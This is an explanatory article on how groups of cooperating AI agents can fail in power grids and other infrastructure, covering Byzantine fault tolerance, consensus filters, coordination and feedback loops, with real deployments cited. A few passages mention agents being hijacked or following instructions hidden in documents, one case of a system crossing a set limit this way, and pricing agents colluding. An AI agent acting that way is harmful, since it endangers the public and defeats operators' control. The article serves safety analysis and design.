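# How cooperating AI agents fail together in critical infrastructure, and how cooperative designs hold up under stress

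## What it means for cooperating AI agents to fail together

Power companies, cloud providers, road authorities and traders have long left fast or repetitive decisions to software. They are now starting to give some of that work to groups of AI agents that they expect to cooperate. An *agent* is software that observes, decides and acts toward a goal without a person approving each step. The services at stake are *critical infrastructure*, the ones whose loss endangers a society: electricity, water, communications, transport, finance, health and the computing they rely on. A group of agents can fail in ways that its members would not fail alone, as a small example from a power grid shows.

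Two neighbouring areas of a grid each have an automatic controller. Two lines, T and P, connect the areas, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. T is carrying 110 and P is carrying 80. The alarm for T reaches both controllers, and each can perform a switching operation that moves 15 megawatts from T to P. One such operation would fix the overload, leaving 95 megawatts on each line. But both controllers act within the same second, so T now carries 80 and P carries 110. P is overloaded by as much as T was, although neither controller malfunctioned. If both respond to the alarm on P in the same way, they will move 30 megawatts back to T and overload it again.

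The case is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary grid engineering. In the simulation model of *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (2012), an overload on a line between two control areas sends an alarm to the operators of both, and the correction has to respect the line limits in both areas. *Controlled Tripping of Overheated Lines Mitigates Power Outages* (2011) builds on the fact that switching off a line redistributes its flow over the others, which relieves the grid only if lines are switched off in the right order. Its scheme recalculates all the flows and then switches off only one overloaded line. Two controllers that decide separately lose both safeguards, because no single calculation covers both actions and the grid changes twice between recalculations.

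### The terms

The events on lines T and P are an example of *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. The swing back and forth afterwards is a *feedback loop*, in which agents react to changes that their own earlier actions caused, so a disturbance grows or keeps returning.

In a *cascade*, one failure raises the load or the error on the next member, and this continues until much of the system has failed. It needs no repeated back-and-forth. In a simulated example in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, an initial failure leaves four lines overloaded, two by about 20 per cent and two by 8. Automatic protection disconnects the two worst after 3.6 hours. Their power shifts to other lines, where the overloads reach 70 and 50 per cent. Within about 40 minutes the last of these lines has also dropped out, and customers who use almost a gigawatt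 have no supply. The utility could have stopped the cascade by adjusting its generators and cutting off 73 megawatts of demand early on.

*Collusion* means that agents cooperate against the interests of those they should serve, as when the bidding software of several power stations learns to keep the price of electricity high.

Distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work as one, has terms for describing groups with unreliable members. A *Byzantine agent* is a member that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. A substation controller that reports different voltages to two neighbours is Byzantine, whether the cause is an intruder or a bad circuit board. Under the standard assumptions, a group can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. *Safety* in this field means never reaching a wrong result, and *liveness* means eventually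 reaching a result. When a payment system's servers lose contact with one another and refuse all payments, they keep safety but give up liveness.

*Topology* is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Pumping stations that all report to one dispatcher form a star, and if the dispatcher goes down, the stations cannot reach each other. Grid engineers use the same word for the pattern of lines and switches, so their "topology control" refers to the physical grid rather than to messaging.

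*Robustness* is how much performance a system keeps during a disturbance, and *resilience* is how well performance recovers afterwards. A network of traffic signals is robust if it still passes 90 per cent of the usual cars during a radio failure. A network that falls to half its usual traffic but is back to normal ten minutes after the radio returns is resilient. *Inter-agent trust* is how readily one agent accepts another's messages or requests without checking them. A dispatching agent shows high trust if it opens a breaker because a maintenance agent asked it to, without checking the state of the line.

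### A classification of group failures

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of agent groups by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree. When we want cooperation and the agents share the same goals, the failure is miscoordination. When we want cooperation and their goals only partly overlap, the failure is conflict, which they define broadly as any outcome in which some agent could have done better without making the others worse off. When agents cooperate where we want competition, as in a market, the failure is collusion. They do not require the intent or secrecy usually implied by that word, because it is hard to say that a pricing program intends anything. They also include the case in which agents with a common goal work together smoothly at something nobody wanted.

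To study miscoordination in road traffic, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. On the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Forty scenes with an outdated model are weak evidence of how often self-driving cars would fail this way, but the experiment shows how training that makes each model drive correctly in its own country can make the two incompatible.

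Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating. If agents really share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can adjust, since nobody gains by lying. That argument is sound, but it doesn't cover cases where agents have no time to talk, have too much to say, or must keep data private. Grid protection often works in fractions of a second, so the two controllers on T and P could well have no time to talk.

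Conflict plays a small part in what follows. Hammond and colleagues think shared goals will most likely arise where a single owner deploys several agents on one task, because the sites are far apart, the job is too complex for one agent, or the others can carry on if one fails. A grid or water company would have the same reasons. Agents with rival owners also meet in infrastructure, but where the owners' interests are nearly the same, the trouble between them looks like miscoordination. For example, two cars on one road both lose far more from a crash than either gains by overtaking. In power markets, where owners really compete, the public has more to fear from collusion between agents than from conflict.

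The three failure modes describe what goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that contribute to these failures, and they warn that the list is incomplete and its items overlap. The examples in this table are illustrations rather than actual incidents.

| Risk factor | How it works | In infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | One controller has the maintenance schedule for a line and its neighbour does not |
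| Network effects | A small change in the members or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | After a rerouting, one faulty sensor feeds every pumping station |
| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour bad habits | Utilities keep buying the controller that clears congestion fastest, and it runs lines closest to their limits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off loops and unpredictable swings | The overload that moves between T and P |
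| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot rely on promises, or bind themselves to bad ones | Two areas each hold idle reserve because neither can count on the other's |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into something with new abilities or goals | Charging, storage and pricing agents together move the price of power |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers get openings that a single agent does not offer | An intruder takes over a maintenance agent and misleads the dispatcher through it |

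Hammond and colleagues class feedback loops as destabilising dynamics, along with cycles, chaos and sudden changes in overall behaviour. A loop is a mechanism and miscoordination is an outcome, so one event can involve both. They treat the group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. If the agents do not learn, these quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings, and a loop can still form, as it does on T and P. If the agents learn, their strategies also change as they adjust to each other, so a pair of controllers that worked well together in March may not in June. Loops do the most harm when they develop faster than the people in charge can respond, as in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

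Testing agents separately can miss failures like the one in the opening case, where either controller would pass any test that left the other one out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* complains that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents, though its overview gives no proof of this. As for how much of this is happening outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, the February 2025 announcement that accompanied the classification, that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged".

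### Three generations of agent

According to *visIT* (2026), a magazine from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, software agents that people could delegate tasks to were a fashionable idea twenty or thirty years ago and then dropped out of sight. The word "agent" has since come back with another meaning, and infrastructure now contains both the old kind and the new.

The oldest kind of cooperating agent is fixed-rule automation, which includes relays, plant control logic, and programs that exchange data and cooperate by rules an engineer wrote. According to Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article for German energy managers, the German Energy Agency still uses "agent" in this sense, for a set of specialised components that control a grid together. Engineers can read the rules, and the same input gives the same output.

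Learned controllers came next. They get their rules from a training procedure, usually run in a simulator, instead of from a programmer. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, developers train several agents by trial and error, often on one shared reward. For example, all the traffic lights in a district might score points when the district's total queue gets shorter. A shared reward gives the lights the same goal, but it also makes it hard for any one light to learn which of its own changes helped. Most work on learned controllers for power grids is still experimental. Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future* describes a learned model, a joint project with the chip maker NVIDIA and the grid operator TransnetBW, that is meant to spot critical states in the German transmission grid and suggest countermeasures. So far it has been shown to work on smaller test grids.

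A *language-model agent* makes its decisions using a large language model that can call tools and send messages. For example, it might read a fault report, run a power-flow program and write to the neighbouring control room. Unlike the two older kinds, it can handle a scanned site plan or an e-mail, but it also has a weakness they lack. Haufe cites the British cyber security agency for the point that a language model cannot reliably tell a document's content from an instruction hidden in it, and the German agency for a case in which a system crossed a set limit for this reason. Haufe advises putting limits in the software around the model (narrow write permissions, a fixed stopping point, a log) and not only in the instructions given to the model.

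In practice the generations come stacked. A language model picks the analysis, a conventional program computes it, and fixed-rule protection still trips the line.

### What utilities use in late 2026

The electricity industry now uses the word "agent" freely but gives the software it describes little authority. In July, Emerson (2026), an American maker of control systems, announced five agents for power and water plants, to be released in the autumn. They work out why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, sort alarms when hundreds arrive together, watch for failing equipment, trace the causes of shutdowns and look for control loops that oscillate. They run in the background and act only with a human operator's approval, so by the strict definition they are advisers. Emerson reports that one found a failed start-up condition in seconds, though this is a manufacturer's claim about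 its own product. It plans another 28. In a plant with thirty-odd agents, the operator would have to notice when two recommendations conflict.

GridCompanion is the German example from the grid control room. Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026), a press release from April, describes a language-model agent that can read the operator's data but cannot change anything. It chooses among conventional analysis programs, runs them and presents the results, while the human operator stays responsible. Three pilot customers are trying it, including Munich's municipal utility, which began with calculations of how power flows through its network. By July, according to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), tests had begun in operational grid environments. Haufe concludes that the system, though called an agent, works as an assistant.

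Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, uses agents for work further from the switchgear. It worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to develop agents that prepare data and carry out parts of the analysis for interconnection studies, the engineering checks a new power plant needs before it may join the grid. According to an AWS figure reported by T&D World, data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours. Conventional simulation software does the physics calculations, and Duke's engineers make all final decisions.

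Haufe describes a pilot at a German distribution company that goes further and lets programs act. One program requests missing documents on its own initiative, and another writes what it has read into the planning data, with staff checking the results. The second program can change records but cannot operate switches, and a fixed sequence determines what happens after each document. Haufe argues that asking whether a system reads or writes, and whether someone can undo the result in time, is more useful than debating what counts as an agent. This is a good test because a wrong entry in a planning file can be corrected days later, while the double correction on T and P cannot wait that long.

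The projects closest to that double correction are still in development. Schäfer and Kummerow, at Fraunhofer, built an agent that clears overloaded lines by rearranging the grid or adjusting transformers, and it did so consistently in first experiments on simulation models. POWER Magazine reports that Siemens Energy is leading a project on "autonomous topology control", with US government funding and partners that include a utility in Orlando, Florida. In it, AI would rank switching options for relieving congestion. The first phase is to produce a prototype, and despite the word "autonomous", operators will review every recommendation. Trade magazines and press releases are too limited a source to show that no utility has given an agent the power to switch.

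Power markets may be adopting AI sooner than control rooms. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that American generators already use AI to bid power into the market, and warns that automated bidding could expose them to charges of market manipulation. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had addressed the use of AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had a formal examination open.

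### Evidence from older machines

Few AI agents have authority over infrastructure, so most of what we know about how groups of them fail comes from other sources. Theorists prove what a group can and cannot do under stated assumptions, and their proofs apply to a real network only as far as it fits those assumptions. Investigators have reconstructed real outages in which older automated systems caused one another to fail, but those systems ran a different kind of software. Simulations let researchers study failures that no utility would let them cause on a real grid, though the results are limited by the model's simplifications. Experiments with teams of language models test the new software itself, mostly on tasks far smaller than running a city's water supply. Auditors and safety engineers add informed opinions, not observations, about what could go wrong.

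The record of older automation is relevant to AI agents because the double correction on T and P does not depend on how either controller reaches its decision. It requires a shared alarm, separate decisions and a shared set of wires, and all three remain if a learned controller or a language model replaces the fixed rules. Hammond and colleagues, who write about advanced AI, likewise say that many of the risks they describe also apply to simpler systems.

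The analogy fails where the behaviour of the software itself matters. Investigators can replay a relay's logic and get the same answer, while a language-model agent may respond to the same alarm differently on two days. An agent may also follow an instruction written in a maintenance report, which a relay cannot do. And if many agents that look different run on the same few models, a possibility Hammond and colleagues raise, they may make the same mistake at the same moment. Old incidents could therefore understate the danger. They could also overstate it, because an agent that can write messages can tell its neighbour that it is about to move 15 megawatts onto P, which most relays cannot do. If the message arrives in time and the neighbour takes account of it, the second correction does not happen.

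## Theory: when a group can agree although some members are faulty

A controller's warning that it is about to move 15 megawatts helps its neighbour only if the warning is true. A damaged or hijacked controller might announce a move and not make it, or tell one neighbour that it will act and another that it won't. In the early 1980s computer scientists worked out how many faulty members a group can contain and still agree. Their results are mathematical proofs, so whether they apply to a power grid depends mainly on how well the grid fits their assumptions.

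### The Byzantine agreement problem

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) describes a group of processors that send each other messages. Each holds a private value, such as a sensor reading. Some of them are faulty and may send false information, and nobody knows which. The non-faulty processors must all end up with the same list of everyone's values, and the entry for each non-faulty processor must be its real value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as every non-faulty processor has the same one.

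Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story about generals camped around a city, some of them traitors. They also reduced the problem to one member sending a value to all the others. All honest receivers must use the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. Repeating this with each member as sender produces the full list.

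With ordinary messages, the problem has a solution if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the size of the group and B is the number of Byzantine members. A group needs at least four agents to tolerate one faulty member, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three. Byzantine faults can be accidental. For example, Lamport and colleagues describe a failing device that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

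### Why three agents cannot tolerate one

A metering agent reports the state of a line to two control agents, North and South. North receives "overloaded". South then tells North that it received "normal" from the metering agent. Either South or the metering agent is faulty, and North has to decide which report to accept.

If South is sending false messages, the meter is working correctly and North must use "overloaded". If the meter is faulty and sent two different reports, North receives the same messages, so it must again use "overloaded". By the same reasoning, South must use "normal". So when the meter is faulty, the two working controllers act on opposite readings of the same line.

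Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often mislead. The formal proof by Pease and colleagues shows that no number of extra message rounds helps. The result for larger groups follows from the case of three. If six controllers could tolerate two faulty ones, three computers could tolerate one faulty computer by each running two of the controllers, which is impossible.

In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault. A former Boeing employee told him that the company's passenger-plane designers had accounted for the problem since finding the work in 1986, but that its military-aircraft and space-station teams still did not understand it several years later.

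A fourth agent solves the problem. The meter reports to three controllers, each passes its report on to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three reports it has, or an agreed default if all three differ. If one controller is faulty, the other two still have two correct reports out of three. If the meter is the faulty agent, all three controllers work correctly and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

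This protection requires many more messages in larger groups. Tolerating B faults takes B + 1 rounds of messages, and no method can guarantee agreement in fewer. With ten agents and three faults, the procedure of Lamport and colleagues takes four rounds and up to 3,024 messages to settle one sender's value, which is slow for agents that need seconds to write a message.

Signatures make the problem easier because the argument about North and South depends on South being able to misreport what the meter sent. If nobody can forge the meter's signature, South can only pass on the real report or withhold it. Lamport and colleagues prove that honest receivers can then agree on what a sender said however many members are faulty, and Lamport's note gives 2B + 1 members as enough in general. But a signature shows only who sent a report, not whether it is right. An agent that misreads a gauge, or obeys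 an instruction hidden in a document, can still sign its false report. If the sensor itself is broken, the procedure ensures only that every controller uses the same wrong number, which is why Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sensors for anything important.

### When not everyone can talk to everyone

The results so far assume that every agent can message every other directly, which is rarely true in infrastructure. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement in a sparser network requires the number of faulty members to be less than a third of the group, as before, and less than half of the network's *connectivity*. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal splits the network in two.

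The second condition is needed because messages now pass through other members, who may alter them. To get a value past B faulty relays, a sender needs 2B + 1 routes that have no relay in common. The faulty members can corrupt at most B of the copies, so at least B + 1 arrive intact, and the receiver accepts a value that arrives by B + 1 separate routes. This fails with fewer routes. In a ring of four members, for example, every message between two opposite members passes through one of the other two. If one of those is faulty, the opposite members may receive conflicting versions and cannot tell which relay altered the message.

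This condition is hard for real networks to meet. A ring of 100 substations has enough members to tolerate 33 faulty ones by the first condition, but its connectivity is 2, so it cannot tolerate even one. A star, whose connectivity is 1, cannot either. Dolev's *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) shows that the two limits are the same whether or not the members know how the network is laid out.

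Broken links also count toward the number of faulty members a group can tolerate. Lamport and colleagues note that, without signatures, a failed line between two processors looks the same as a failure of one of them. A storm that brings down communication lines therefore leaves a group less able to cope with an intruder.

### Safety against liveness

All these procedures need to detect missing messages, which in practice requires a time limit. This works only if messages have a known maximum delay and the members' clocks roughly agree. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer start from a proof by Fischer and colleagues that, without a limit on delay, no procedure can guarantee agreement if even one member may fail. The others cannot tell whether a silent member has stopped or is just slow. If they wait, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, they may find that the member was slow and has meanwhile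 acted on something else.

A group of seven controllers can tolerate two faulty members. They cannot wait for all seven replies, because two may never come, so they act once five agree. Any two sets of five share at least three members, and at least one of those three is honest. An honest member does not back two conflicting results, so the group cannot reach both. Pease and colleagues rely on the same kind of overlap in their proof. With six controllers, the group could count on only four replies, and two sets of four might share only the two faulty members. It would have to choose between safety and liveness, because acting on four replies risks conflicting results and waiting for a fifth risks never acting.

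Now a radio failure splits the seven into a group of four and a group of three. Neither group has the five members needed to act, so the rule preserves safety but gives up liveness. If the engineers instead let each group act alone, both stay live, but one may open a switch that the other is relying on to stay closed.

Whether a group should wait for agreement or act without it depends on the service. A payment system can refuse transactions for an hour, but an overloaded line keeps heating while its controllers wait for enough votes. In the cascade simulated in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics*, the first lines to fail lasted for hours before failing, long enough to restore a radio link. When there are only seconds to act, each site needs a rule it can follow without consulting the others, such as having a relay disconnect its own line.

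### The trimming filter

Many joint decisions are about a number and need only close agreement. For these, agents can use a method that takes far fewer resources. Each agent collects the others' values, sorts them together with its own, drops the B lowest and the B highest, and averages the rest. Engineers call such methods *mean-subsequence-reduced* algorithms.

Suppose seven controllers must agree on how many megawatts of reserve to hold. Five are honest and estimate 10, 12, 14, 15 and 18. Two are faulty and report 0 and 50. With B set to 2, each controller drops the two lowest values, 0 and 10, and the two highest, 18 and 50. The remaining values, 12, 14 and 15, average 13.7, close to the honest average of 13.8.

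The surviving values always lie within the range of the honest ones, here 10 to 18. If a value above 18 survived, it would be false, and so would the two highest values, which the filter dropped. That would make three false values, but only two controllers are faulty. The same reasoning applies to values below 10.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) points out that a liar can still do damage by staying inside that range. The table shows what the two faulty controllers can achieve with different reports.

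| False reports | Values that survive | Filtered average | Plain average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 12, 14, 15 | 13.7 | 17.0 |
| 50 and 50 | 14, 15, 18 | 15.7 | 24.1 |
| 18 and 18 | 14, 15, 18 | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| 10 and 10 | 10, 12, 14 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

The liars gain nothing by reporting 50 twice instead of 18 twice, and whatever they report, the result stays between 12.0 and 15.7. When the lies are as subtle as 18, the filter does slightly worse than a plain average because it also discards honest values, but it limits how far the liars can move the result.

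The liars can also send low values to one honest controller and high values to another, so that the two compute 12.0 and 15.7. They have not agreed yet, but all the honest values now lie within a range less than half as wide as before, and repeating the exchange narrows it further. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) requires that the honest values converge on one number and that they never leave the range in which they started. The paper calls the second condition safety, a narrower use of the word than in the previous section.

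That protection is weaker when the honest values start further apart. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of sensors that measure the same thing and differ only slightly, so any value within the range of honest readings will do. Under stress, the honest readings may be much further apart because conditions in a flood or blackout differ from site to site, and a lying member can then shift the result further. The filter also works only where an average makes sense, which rules out decisions such as whether to open a breaker or leave it closed.

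The N ≥ 3B + 1 limit also applies when members only need to agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues prove that generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other face the same limit as generals who need to agree exactly.

### Why many links are not enough

An agent using the filter needs to hear only from its neighbours, not know the map of the network, but the network then needs more than high connectivity for the agents to agree. For example, eight controllers might be split into a western and an eastern group of four, with each controller linked to the other three in its group and to one partner in the other group. The western controllers start at 10 and the eastern ones at 18. With B set to 1, a western controller sorts 10, 10, 10, 10 and 18, drops one value at each end, and is left with 10. The eastern controllers stay at 18 in the same way, so the two groups never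 agree even though no controller is faulty.

This network has a connectivity of 4, more than Dolev's condition requires for one faulty member. With groups of fifty, the connectivity would be 50 and the groups would still be deadlocked. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes this type of deadlock, which occurs because each agent treats the only value it receives from outside its group as possibly false.

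LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure, *network robustness*, which describes a network's links rather than its performance during a disturbance. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The eight controllers are only 1-robust, since each has a single neighbour outside its group. The filter is sure to succeed if the network is (2B + 1)-robust, because some member then always receives at least 2B + 1 outside values and drops at most 2B of them. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) reports that the filter fails on some networks that are only 2B-robust, and describes the stricter requirement as a trade-off for a method that is easy to compute.

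The guarantee allows up to B faulty neighbours for each agent rather than B in the whole network, so a large network can tolerate many more than B faulty members if they are spread out.

When stress cuts links between agents, this margin shrinks at a known rate. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) states that if every agent loses up to k of its incoming links, an r-robust network is still (r − k)-robust. A 5-robust network can tolerate two faulty neighbours per agent. The guarantee drops to one faulty neighbour once each agent has lost two links, and to none after four.

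Lost links can make the filter fail even if every member is honest. A controller with B set to 2 and only three neighbours left has four values, including its own, and the filter removes all four. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) makes the same point about robots, which can fail to converge when they have too few neighbours, even if all of them cooperate. So an engineer who raises B to guard against more intruders also makes the group easier to break up by cutting links. If a network splits in two, each half can still settle on a number within the original honest range, but the two numbers may differ.

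### How the assumptions fit infrastructure

Every guarantee above requires someone to choose B, the assumed maximum number of faulty members, in advance. Dolev explains that without such a limit, a processor whose messages conflict with everyone else's can never rule out that it is the only honest one. Anand and Pappas, who tried the filter on teams of language-model agents, write that defenders rarely know the exact number of faults and have at best an upper limit. Setting B too low can let faulty values through the filter. In the reserve example, if the two faulty controllers both report 50 and the others have set B to 1, one of the 50s survives and raises the average to 21.8, well above any honest estimate.

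**Timing and identity.** Relays on dedicated lines can meet a fixed deadline, but a language-model agent's reply time depends on the length of its answer and the load on an outside provider's servers. A long time limit slows every decision, while a short one causes slow honest members to be counted as faulty. The proofs also assume that a receiver knows who sent each message. Lamport and colleagues recommend fixed lines because a switching network that carries the messages can itself be faulty. A message platform shared by agents can be faulty in the same way, so unless the agents sign their messages, the platform counts as a member that might send false ones.

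**Independent faults.** The theorems hold whenever there are no more than B faults, whether or not the faults are independent. Independence matters when an engineer decides how large B must be. Suppose that each of seven controllers has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given moment, and that the group can tolerate two faults. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more at once is about 1 in 29,000. If all seven are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 100.

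Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they see different data and some of their errors are random. No theorem can settle where they fall, so it has to be measured. The question is urgent for language models because ordinary mistakes count as faults. Lee and colleagues class an agent that follows the rules but gives a wrong answer as Byzantine, just like a hostile one. If five of seven controllers run the same model and misread the same maintenance report as calling for 30 megawatts, while the other two correctly read 12, the filter drops both correct values and all seven settle on 30.

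## Theory: how sensible local decisions add up to a failure

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a group can also fail when every member behaves well. Agents may fail to settle which of them should act. They may all act and overshoot, or each may protect its own equipment and push its load onto a neighbour.

### Choosing who acts

The overload on line T needs one switching operation, and either controller can perform it. If both run the same program, with no randomness, and receive the same alarm, they will do the same thing, so the line gets two operations or none. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two identical robots that must take different charging bays but, whatever strategy they share, both drive to the same bay.

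Identical agents can use chance to avoid all making the same choice. Suppose n agents each act independently with probability p. Any of the n could be the one that acts, and the other n − 1 must all stay out, so the chance that exactly one acts is np(1−p)^(n−1). This chance is highest when p = 1/n, which follows from a proof in *Strategic Contention Resolution in Multiple Channels* (2018). It is then (1−1/n)^(n−1), which is 50 per cent for two agents, about 39 per cent for ten, and approaches about 37 per cent as the group grows.

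With ten agents, no agent acts 35 per cent of the time, and two or more act 26 per cent of the time. If failed attempts were harmless, the group could retry and would succeed within five attempts 91 per cent of the time. On T and P, though, a double operation is the harm the controllers are trying to avoid.

If five of the ten agents drop out unnoticed, the rest keep acting with probability 1/10 and succeed 33 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if they had switched to 1/5. The probability p need not be exact. Bender, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler*, prove that a value within a factor of two of the ideal still succeeds a fixed share of the time, while one that is far off almost never does. For example, a hundred agents that each acted with probability 1/10 would succeed about three times in ten thousand.

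All of this assumes that the agents' random choices are independent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of four copies of a language model decide separately whether to take part in a task, aiming for a third of the group to do so. When all four received the same identifier, 91 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88 per cent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's were unanimous, compared with 19 and 22 per cent for independent choices. The models mostly behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of its range. When they were explicitly told to choose randomly and independently, 61 and 69 per cent of groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number worked, and the models followed it in all 768 answers.

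Engineers run into this problem because they copy software. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one to work. If each taxi has a permit for only one destination, there is nothing to decide. If the taxis are identical, the best strategy they can share is to toss a coin, which leaves one group stranded half the time. A developer who retrained the taxis one at a time would see no gain, because every choice does equally well against a coin-tosser, although changing both together would solve the problem.

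People get around this problem with conventions, roles and signals. A *convention* is a rule that everyone already follows, such as keeping right. For T and P, the rule might be that the area sending the power acts. A convention needs no messages, but every member must follow the same one and read the situation the same way. If the power changes direction and one controller's data are a second old, both may conclude that they are the sender. *A stochastic behavioral model and a `microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* describes how conventions can also differ from one region to another. Such a difference kept the cars trained on American and Indian rules from clearing a path for the ambulance.

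Copies of a language model do not reliably find such a rule on their own. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, telling them only that the other player ran the same model. When the two copies had to choose different options, several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible, well below what independent random choices would earn. Two larger commercial models did much better but were not tested in bigger teams. In a cooking game described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents all went to the same station, and none prepared the ingredients it needed.

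A *role* assigns the job to one named member, and the group always succeeds while that member is working. If five of ten agents drop out at random, the role holder is among them half the time, and then nobody acts. The resulting 50 per cent success rate is still better than the 33 per cent from chance, and a named deputy would improve it further. But the deputy needs a time limit for taking over, and if the role holder is only slow and misses that limit, both act.

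A *shared signal* works like a traffic light, where everyone sees the same thing and a fixed rule turns it into different instructions. A clock is enough if the controllers take turns by the minute. Bender and colleagues studied how much a shared signal helps when an opponent decides which agents are awake at each step, and every agent must get one message through a channel that carries one at a time. With a shared clock and shared random numbers, the agents can make a common guess at how many are awake and choose p to match. The share of steps that succeed then falls only in proportion to 1/log n. Without either resource, no method does better than about (log n)/n, which is little better than the 1/n rule. For a thousand agents, leaving constant factors aside, one step in ten succeeds with both resources and one in a hundred with neither.

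The shared numbers in this scheme set only the common probability, and each agent makes a private random draw. The language models with one shared identifier had no private draw, so sharing the identifier made things worse. A signal must also reach every agent, because any that lose it can rely only on chance.

### Correcting too much

When a correction can be divided, the controllers don't have to decide which of them acts. The two controllers could each move 7.5 megawatts from T to P, but the right share depends on how many others are also correcting.

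Suppose an area of the grid is short of x megawatts, and each of n controllers corrects a fraction k of the shortfall it measures. Together they correct a fraction g = nk at each step, where g is the group's *gain*. If their readings are current, the next shortfall is x(t+1) = (1−g)x(t), which shrinks toward zero if g is between 0 and 2. If g is between 1 and 2, it alternates between shortfall and surplus as it shrinks. On T and P, each of the two controllers corrected the whole imbalance, so g was exactly 2, and the overload moved back and forth without growing or shrinking.

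However, readings are usually a little old. With one step of delay, the controllers respond to the previous shortfall, so x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1). Substituting x(t) = zᵗ gives z² − z + g = 0. For g above 1/4, the shortfall swings, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √g per step, so they die away only if g is below 1. A second step of delay lowers the limit on g to about 0.62.

The table follows a shortfall of 100 megawatts when each controller corrects a share of 0.15. Negative numbers are surpluses.

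| Controllers | g | Readings | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | current | 100 | 25 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | current | 100 | −50 | 25 | −13 | 6 | −3 |
| 15 | 2.25 | current | 100 | −125 | 156 | −195 | 244 | −305 |
| 5 | 0.75 | one step old | 100 | 100 | 25 | −50 | −69 | −31 |
| 10 | 1.5 | one step old | 100 | 100 | −50 | −200 | −125 | 175 |
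| 15 | 2.25 | one step old | 100 | 100 | −125 | −350 | −69 | 719 |

Ten controllers are stable with current readings, but with delayed ones their swings grow by about 22 per cent per step. The largest group that stays stable with this delay is six, so a utility that added controllers one at a time would see no instability until the seventh. On a real grid the swings would soon hit equipment limits, which this model leaves out.

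Electricity prices can produce the same loop. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market in which consumers pay the wholesale price. The grid operator does not know how they will react, so in the basic version it sets each price as if demand will not change. A high price makes consumers cut back, the operator then sees low demand and sets a low price, and consumption rises again.

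The swings die away if consumers react less strongly to price than producers do. *Price elasticity* is the percentage by which consumption falls, or production rises, when the price goes up by 1 per cent. If consumers' elasticity is 0.8 times that of producers, a price that is 10 per cent too high leads to one about 8 per cent too low, and then to one about 6.4 per cent too high. If it is 1.2 times, the swings grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4 per cent. Near the balance point, prices behave as in the model without delay, and an elasticity ratio of 1 corresponds to a gain of 2.

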